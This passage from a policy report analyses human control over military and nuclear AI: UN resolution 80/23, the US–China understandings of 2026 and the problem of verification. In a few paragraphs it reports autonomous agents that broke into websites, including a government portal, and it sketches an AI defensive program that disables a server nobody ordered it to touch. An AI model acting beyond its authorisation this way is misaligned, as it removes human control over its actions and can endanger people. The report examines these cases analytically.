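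Sullivan said he was not predicting any further steps after Lima and had no assurances from Trump's team that it would carry the agreement forward. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to more talks. The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office nine weeks after the statement. Dean had also asked Russia to make the promise, but Russia was not part of the agreement.

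A second step, agreeing on how far officers may rely on AI when they assess a warning, would be harder than the first. Diplomats could settle the principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and presidents could announce it. For the second step, the two governments would have to send people who run warning systems and know their faults, and let them discuss both.

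## The United Nations vote of December 2025 on AI in nuclear command

A year after the Lima statement, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, although they had promised much the same thing in 2022. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it. China abstained, although the resolution quoted China's statement with the United States and urged other countries to make similar ones. India and Pakistan also abstained.

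Mexico submitted the draft on 15 October 2025, together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, joined as sponsors. None of the sixteen countries has nuclear weapons.

### What resolution 80/23 contains

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. Its preamble gives reasons, and its four numbered paragraphs set out what the Assembly wants.

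In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This covers the whole chain from the sensor to the missile, whether or not it uses AI, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Assembly did not define control or oversight. A government could argue that a general who runs a warning network oversees it, even if nobody checks its individual reports. The paragraph also does not prohibit AI in these systems. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a disarmament campaign's newsletter, urged all states to support the draft but noted that it would not necessarily rule out such uses of AI.

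In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that commit them to keeping command systems containing AI under human control and oversight, and to ensuring that these systems do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The policies should also put these commitments into practice, and governments should voluntarily tell "relevant forums" how they do so, as far as national security allows. This is the most demanding paragraph, because a government that took it seriously would have to describe arrangements it normally keeps secret. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) uses "nuclear-weapon States" to mean only the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. If the term has the same meaning here, the paragraph does not apply to the other four nuclear-armed states.

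Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in the UN's disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums, but does not specify any measures. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The preamble warns that AI might distort the information leaders receive, shorten the time they have to respond, or produce false outputs. It then cites two earlier promises. One is the Lima sentence on human control, from China and the United States. The drafters placed it in the context of military AI and cut the words "the need to", so the two countries appear to have promised to maintain human control. The other is the Western promise of 2022, which the preamble credits to France and the United Kingdom but not to the United States, perhaps because the drafters doubted that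 the Trump administration still stood by it.

### How states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the vote to 6 November 2025, but the UN General Assembly's official *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives 31 October, and a transcript of the 31 October meeting includes the vote. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The six nuclear-armed opponents, Argentina and Burundi voted against it in the committee. The same eight states and the Central African Republic voted against it in the Assembly.

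The committee also voted separately on the preamble's passage about AI's technical faults and on paragraph 4, which concerns returning to the subject in 2026.

| State | AI's technical faults | Return to the subject in 2026 | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No |
| France | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
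| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| All states (yes–no–abstained) | 94–8–47 | 101–7–43 | 115–8–44 |

Pakistan's delegate told the committee that his country had supported paragraph 4, but the official record lists it as abstaining.

Most of America's allies abstained on the draft as a whole, including Japan, South Korea and all 29 NATO members other than the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, voted in favour.

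The nuclear subject affected how some states voted. On the same day in December, the Assembly adopted a wider resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions, but China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom neither opposed the wider one nor abstained on it.

### The reasons governments gave

France's delegate explained the vote on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records her objecting, in one sentence of a long speech about many resolutions, that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. She then repeated the three countries' commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Three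 days later, the American delegate referred the committee to this joint statement. The Trump administration thus publicly reaffirmed the 2022 promise in the autumn of 2025, through the same speech that explained its vote against the resolution.

Their objection has some merit. The preamble mentions benefits, but mainly for disarmament, such as better verification and transparency. It does not mention fewer false alarms or better warning, where AI might help most. Switzerland also thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Yet Switzerland voted in favour, and Japan, which wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, abstained, so the missing benefits do not explain why the three Western powers went as far as voting no.

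Mexico had already made concessions. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back".

RSIS reports that Russia opposed the resolution because it thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. This is an objection to the order of the talks, so Russia's view of human control remains unclear. That order would also let Russia decide when the General Assembly could begin, since the nuclear-weapon states cannot hold their talks without Russia.

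There is a little more evidence about what Russians want from AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. She found that Russian sources value AI for detecting threats quickly, predicting damage and supporting commanders' decisions. Some also see a use for it in planning retaliation. Her comparison summarizes a public debate and cannot show what Russia has installed in its nuclear command system.

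China's delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft but said that some paragraphs put too much emphasis on the risks of military AI. He said they also touched on "sensitive issues" such as nuclear command without adequately addressing the concerns of nuclear-weapon states, an objection that would apply to almost any resolution on this subject. He described China's nuclear weapons as safe, reliable and controllable, but did not repeat the Lima sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

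India's delegate stated that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. He abstained because states had no common understanding of the concepts involved, because AI might improve nuclear command, and because "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but it wants the country to upgrade the system and avoid "doctrinal rigidity" as its rivals adopt AI. A government can more easily keep open the option of using AI in nuclear command if it has not voted for a broad rule.

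Pakistan also affirmed that only humans should decide on nuclear use. Its main complaint was that the draft was too narrow. It argued that in regions with nuclear weapons, AI used for decision support and in fully autonomous systems can cause escalation even outside nuclear command. This concern is sensible, given that Pakistan had to interpret an unexplained Indian cruise missile in 2022. Pakistan was also the only nuclear-armed state to support the passage on AI's technical faults. But it shared China's concern about secrecy, and said the draft overlooked how differently states treat information about their command systems.

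Counting India and Pakistan, at least six of the nine nuclear-armed states had now said that humans would or should make the decision. Israel's delegate explained his votes on two other nuclear resolutions but did not mention this one.

### The same promise at the military AI summits

The Western votes look stranger when compared with the document endorsed at the Seoul summit in September 2024. South Korea hosted the summit, the second of the Dutch-led summits on responsible military AI, and about sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed its "Blueprint for Action". The document's paragraph on nuclear weapons used the Western wording on actions critical to informing and executing decisions, and added that this did not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

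The Seoul paragraph covered warning and advice, as resolution 80/23 does, so the breadth of the UN demand cannot have been the only obstacle. The Seoul text differed from the resolution in that it was voluntary and did not ask nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines or report on them. Like the Western promise, it also covered only "critical" actions, without defining them. South Korea itself abstained on the UN draft a year later and voted against the passage on technical faults.

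The United States had become warier of such texts in general by February 2026, when it did not join the A Coruña declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed. American diplomats had already opposed the wider resolution on military AI in New York. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes them as calling any attempt to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

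### The treaty review as a forum

Several governments would have liked to take the issue to the NPT, whose members hold a review conference every five years. Zimbabwe's delegate wanted nuclear-weapon states to account for their disarmament at these conferences, the next of which was due in 2026. Paragraph 3 of the resolution also mentions meetings of treaty members.

The treaty has an advantage over the General Assembly because the five nuclear-weapon states accept it as the proper place to discuss their obligations. France, the United Kingdom and the United States chose it for their own promise in 2022. But a review conference adopts its final document by consensus, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 both failed to agree on one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so a rule agreed there would not cover four of the nine nuclear-armed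 states.

### The principle, or the right to define it

The vote could mean that nuclear-armed states do not really accept human control and endorse it only when doing so requires nothing of them. On this view, a state that meant its promise would have voted for a non-binding text that repeated it. The vote could also mean that these states accept the principle but will not let other countries define it.

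Their statements support the second reading. No nuclear-armed state whose reasons are known argued that a machine should decide, and three of those that voted against the resolution repeated their own broader promise when explaining their votes. No state asked for a separate vote on paragraph 1, which contains the demand, but this is limited evidence because a state that rejects the whole text has no need to single out one paragraph.

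The vote on paragraph 4 is more revealing because the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and Israel voted against it even though it only required the Assembly to discuss the subject again. The United States may have had another motive, since it wanted the committee to vote on recurring nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually, but that does not explain why the other four voted against the paragraph.

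RSIS argues that these states feared even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about their conduct. France's speech gives this some support, though the relevant passage concerns a different text, the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. France's representative rejected any argument that the treaty contributes to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind states through general practice. Diplomats who worry about a treaty having that effect will also be careful about a resolution that begins with "demands".

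But the right to define human control matters because the definition determines which military uses of AI are allowed. India and the Western powers complained that the text left out AI's benefits because they want to use AI in their armed forces, and India specifically mentioned nuclear command. Some of those uses would break the rule if, for example, the General Assembly ever decided that human control required an officer to see the original sensor data. The second reading is therefore more convincing, but it is not very reassuring, because a government that writes its own definition can make the promise of human control fit whatever it has built.

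Non-nuclear states have a good claim to a say, because the fallout and collapse of trade from a nuclear war would reach them too. But they know very little about the systems they want to regulate. Switzerland supported the resolution but conceded that the text did not address what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons, or explain concretely how the follow-up should work. Switzerland also thought the passage on technical faults confused general computer problems with those of AI.

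### What a revised text could gain

Paragraph 4 gave Mexico another chance in the Assembly's 2026 session. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to prepare a summary of that year's Geneva talks on military AI for delegates in the same committee at that session.

In the 2025 votes, Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the whole text but voted to return to the subject, and Japan offered to keep talking to Mexico. A revised draft with a paragraph on AI's possible benefits for early warning might win over some of these allies. It would do less to persuade China, which objected to discussing nuclear command in this way at all, or Russia, which wanted the nuclear-weapon states to talk first.

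## The Trump–Xi understandings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. After the third meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that people must be involved in major military actions. This commitment would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons. However, it is known only from Bessent's spoken account.

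### Beijing in May and Washington in September

Trump's visit to Beijing, from 13 to 15 May, was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Caixin's *U.S., China Forge ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’ in Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents gave the relationship a new label, "constructive strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side would gain by striking first, but here it describes the whole relationship, including trade. The visit ended without a joint statement, and competition over AI continued, according to AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026).

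AI moved up the agenda in September. The weekend before the Washington summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York. Lonergan writes that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". They took place during trade talks, so the officials who prepared the channel were mainly responsible for economic policy.

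Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late the next evening, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published a report of the talks through Xinhua and a list of outcomes through its foreign ministry.

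### The September accounts side by side

The American column below follows the fact sheet as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Lonergan and Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese column combines Xinhua's report of the talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), with the foreign ministry's list as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

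| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both sides agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", even in Trump's remarks |
| Dialogue | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
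| Misuse | No line reported | The two countries can jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
| Human control | No line reported | Xi: humans must keep control of AI |
| Military use | No line reported | Not mentioned |

The lines on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that officials must have negotiated them. But in Xinhua's report of September 2026, only Xi states the line on human control. Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Lonergan reads the line as an echo of the 2024 statement, but in 2024 both governments reported that both presidents had affirmed the principle.

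Xi's line also applies to all AI, from chatbots to missile guidance, so it commits China to very little in any particular case. Lonergan notes that China regards AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. "Human control" may therefore partly mean the Party's control over what AI systems tell Chinese citizens.

The dispute over the name could matter if the two governments ever write a longer text. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but the term literally means machines far more capable than people. A literal reading could exclude a program that sorts radar signals, which is AI and could mislead a president, but which few engineers would call super intelligent.

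### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

The presidents met again on the afternoon of 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In China's written account, the Xinhua report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not mention weapons or armed forces. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", so Xinhua now used his term, though only when reporting his words. The part of the report on what both sides agreed doesn't mention AI, but it does mention an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", which the two governments have yet to write.

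The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had made a more specific agreement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

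Bessent presented an agreement that already existed, but Trump's own remarks were vaguer and seemed to describe something he and Xi had yet to work out. On the day of the meeting he told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's report from Hong Kong, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*. At the White House on 20 November he said, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

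Bessent's account still deserves some weight. *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from Taiwan's UDN, lists him among the participants in the meeting. The position he attributed to Xi fits what Chinese officials had said before. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control. Xi may well have agreed when Trump raised the subject, or raised it himself.

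A remark reported only by Bessent is weaker than the Lima sentence, which both governments published in nearly the same words. American officials could quote Xi's 2015 pledge on commercial hacking when they accused China of breaking it, but if a Chinese weapon acted on its own in 2027, they would have only Bessent's account to quote.

UDN's list of attendees includes the US secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury and the Chinese foreign and finance ministers, but no defence minister or military commander from either side. The presidents, who command their countries' forces, are the only people on it who would have to turn the understanding into military orders.

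### What counts as "major" and "involved"

In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Bessent did not specify which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

His wording also varied. He first spoke of "any" military decisions, then of "major military actions", and later in the interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear strike is obviously major, and a warship's gun automatically shooting down an incoming missile probably isn't, but most of the cases that matter fall in between, such as a single drone strike near a border or an attack on a power company's computers. Small actions often cause crises between rival powers,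 as when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001. A rule that covers only "major" operations would not apply to an autonomous drone in the fighter's place.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". A general who approves an offensive is involved in it, even if software then chooses every target. The last of Bessent's three versions covers only the launch of an operation, so it would allow a person to start the operation and leave the rest to machines. Most autonomous weapons would meet that standard, because a person normally activates them.

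The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but requires less of the humans involved. It probably adds nothing on nuclear weapons, because Xi had already agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use them. Its value would lie in conventional war, where armies want to give AI more autonomy, but its wording is loosest there.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that if nobody defines which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He expects deadly mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also said the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies.

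This undermines Bessent's claim that the understanding has nothing to do with the two countries' competition. If armies compete on speed, a requirement to wait for a person puts an army at a disadvantage, which grows as the person does more. A commander can keep a person "involved" with almost no delay, but real control takes time. An army that gives its officers that time needs some assurance that the other side is doing the same.

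### The dialogue and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a speech in which Bessent said the United States had begun by "establishing a new dialogue" and was still setting up the direct channel. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

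The governments may count the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, but there appears to be no public report that experts met separately that month or that the channel is working. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Brazil's Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that the two sides had yet to settle the channel's details.

The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked "who sits at each end" and whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash. EconoTimes found that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the Treasury runs the American end, as Bessent's role suggests, a warning about a military network might reach the Pentagon only after passing through officials who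 usually deal with tariffs and sanctions.

The armed forces are working on a separate arrangement. On 26 September China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. A working group of American and Chinese defence officials held its first meeting on the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon described no specific agreements, and the article does not list AI among the topics.

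### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

Shortly before the September summit, the Brookings Institution in Washington published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each proposed more precise rules. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas, according to another Reuters report, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times.

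Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit rules that forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems, and he proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

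These rules address a danger that the Lima statement omits. An AI system could make a leader more likely to launch nuclear weapons even if it had no control over them.

### An intrusion misread as an attack

Jiang says this might begin when one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. Sisson adds that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The victim would struggle to tell whether the system's action was accidental or ordered.

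To see how the proposals would work, suppose that an American program guards a military network and has standing permission to disable computers that attack the network. It detects unusual traffic and traces it to a server in China. The traffic comes from a Chinese spying program that is only copying files. The American program disables the server, which also carries messages for China's nuclear forces. Officers in Beijing see part of their command network stop working. They know that an enemy planning a first strike would want to cut those links, and they may have minutes to advise their leaders. Nobody in Washington ordered the server disabled, and perhaps nobody there knows that it happened.

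Sisson's rule would have required the American program to get a person's approval before disabling the server. But the program would first have to recognise that the server supported nuclear command, which China would not advertise. The two governments could exchange lists of protected networks, much as India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites. But an attacker could use such a list to find targets, and a computer network is easier to attack secretly than a reactor.

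The rule would allow a cyberattack on nuclear command as long as a person had ordered it, and the Chinese officers would be just as frightened. A complete ban would be safer, but it would require both armed forces to give up an option they may value in a war.

At the next stage, the Americans could use Jiang's hotline to tell the Chinese that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because an officer could send it before knowing what had happened and without admitting fault. A message alone would not prove anything, since a government planning a real attack would also call it an accident. But the Americans could back it up by stopping the program and helping to restore the server, both of which the Chinese could observe.

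Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Reuters, doubts the value of the existing military hotline, partly because Chinese officials refused American calls in 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A crisis that unfolds in minutes would be over by then. A new telephone line does not solve this problem unless Chinese leaders authorise a duty officer to reply without waiting for them.

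OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if a similar incident involved sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. The break-ins showed that a program can break into a government's computers without any government ordering it to, though the agents did not enter a nuclear command network, which would be much better protected than a public website.

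Russia has a particular reason to worry about such accidents, because an intrusion that cut its leaders' communications could meet one of Perimeter's three conditions for passing on the power to launch.

### Two meanings of human control

Jiang wants a shared definition because the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The experts in his own dialogue know this difficulty well. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they decided they needed two parallel lists of AI terms, one by the Americans and one by the Chinese, to understand what the other side meant.

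The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launching the weapon, by studying what it does and where it will go. China, by contrast, classes an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started.

The United States and China could each call its own drone swarm human-controlled and the other's reckless. If a commander carefully studies a swarm of attack drones and sends it against a tank column but cannot recall it, the swarm could satisfy the American test while lacking the means of stopping it that China emphasises. A swarm that has an off switch but picks its own targets, with no one reviewing them, would fall outside China's category of unacceptable weapons, although an American lawyer might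 ask what judgement anyone had exercised.

Given the record in Geneva, the two governments are unlikely to agree on a general definition soon. A short list of actions that always need a fresh human order might be easier to negotiate. Sisson's rule on cyberattacks is an example, since it names the act and the targets. The governments would still have to agree that standing permission a general signed months earlier does not count as a fresh order.

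The two governments also differ in who could negotiate such a list. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI. Reuters notes that the US government spreads responsibility across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### Chips and autonomous forces

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. China's foreign ministry called the new rules economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Xi greeted Trump at the airport, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

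American policy had earlier moved the other way, when Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that reportedly none had reached China by the time it was written. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counts restrictions on the H200 among the controls that the United States had eased. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few.

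The controls give Chinese officials a reason to suspect any American proposal for restraint. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Yet the new controls did not prevent the meeting or, if Bessent is right, the understanding. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks on AI. CSIS puts that lead at months for the most advanced models, so that freedom may not last. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

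Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position is consistent with his talk of joint guardrails with Xi, because he would answer only to China if he dropped a bilateral promise. This helps explain why his administration voted against the UN resolution and then claimed a similar principle as an achievement of his trip.

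Both countries' military plans make even the bilateral promise harder to keep. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The United States plans a command for autonomous warfare, whose officers would have a professional interest in giving machines more freedom. They could accept a rule that a person must be "involved" in launching a major operation, but they would probably resist one that required a person to approve each target.

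### The end of New START

The nuclear background also worsened in 2026, when New START expired on 5 February. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. No inspections had taken place since 2020, first because of the pandemic and later because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia had said it would keep to the numerical limits, but after February no treaty obliged either country to do so.

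The end of the treaty makes restraint on AI harder, even though the treaty did not restrict AI. A government that expects its rival's arsenal to grow will worry more about losing its own missiles in a first strike. This gives it more reason to prepare to launch on warning, and to want software that speeds up the decision. The treaty's regular data exchanges also brought together officials who knew the nuclear forces in detail, and a discussion of AI in warning systems would need such people.

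Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has consistently refused three-way reductions on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. By the 2024 estimates, the United States could have scrapped half its warheads and still had more than three times as many as China. But China's arsenal is growing, so American planners are reluctant to accept limits that bind only the United States and Russia. According to UDN, Trump said on his flight home from Shenzhen that Xi agreed with the idea of limits, but that it was very hard for anyone with 4,000 weapons to offer to give up half.

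A promise of human control avoids this argument, much as the 1972 naval rules avoided comparing fleets. The same promise can apply to an arsenal of any size, and it doesn't reduce the number of warheads.

### The three-power declaration

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a short "Declaration toward Peace". *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists four broad areas of agreement: UN reform, more production of refined fuel, immunity for state officials, and the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear-weapon states had endorsed that principle in a joint statement in January 2022.

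The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. They announced no reductions and no negotiations on a treaty to follow New START. The declaration doesn't mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Putin told reporters that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

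AI is not among the four areas, and neither account mentions a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. This was a missed opportunity, because the United States and China had already agreed on such a sentence in Lima, and Russia was the largest nuclear power that had not joined them. American officials had asked Russia for a similar statement in 2024. Adding the Lima sentence would have required no arms cuts or inspections. The published accounts do not show whether anyone proposed it or whether Russia refused.

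The promised dialogue could still take up the subject. Russia opposed the 2025 UN resolution because it wanted the nuclear-weapon states to talk among themselves first, and three of the five have now promised to talk about nuclear risks. The other two, France and the United Kingdom, have promised human control since 2022 but were not in Shenzhen. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials of the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. If they do, Russia will find it harder to argue that the discussion has to begin elsewhere.

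## How a promise of human control could be checked

Neither the Lima statement nor the 2026 understandings came with a way to check them. Even if every nuclear-armed state declared that humans would stay in control, there would be no simple way to verify that they did, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

A specific example shows why such a promise is hard to check. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no AI system may start or transmit a nuclear launch order. This rule would not cover AI used for warning or advice, so it is about as simple as a rule on AI in nuclear command can be.

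### What an inspector would need to see

An American inspector in China would first need a list of every route by which an order can reach a missile, including the backups that take over if the main command posts are lost. On each route, she would have to find the computers that handle the order and determine whether their software was trained on data or written by hand as rules. She would also have to determine whether the software could produce a valid order by itself, which depends on who or what holds the codes. Finally, she would need some assurance that the same software would still be running after she left. A Chinese inspector in the United States would need all of this for a system with more than 250 components.

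Missile silos are far easier to check than launch software. A silo takes months to build, stays where it is and shows up in satellite photographs, so a rival can count silos without permission and see any that are built later. Launch software runs on a secret network, and an engineer could replace it within hours of an inspector's departure, just as an officer could reload the targets after the 1994 missile-aiming pledge.

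*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told apart two missiles that looked identical from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons the warheads emitted. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer.

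Software has no such signature. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations, even at a large AI data centre. Researchers are trying to translate a trained model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

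### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because states refuse inspections that would reveal more than whether they are cheating. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a state that wants to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

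In a mathematical model of this problem, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. An agreement works only if monitoring reveals enough that cheating would probably fail, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. If openness carried no military risk, the two states could always find a workable agreement and would never need perfect monitoring. If openness is risky, there may be no level of access that meets both conditions.

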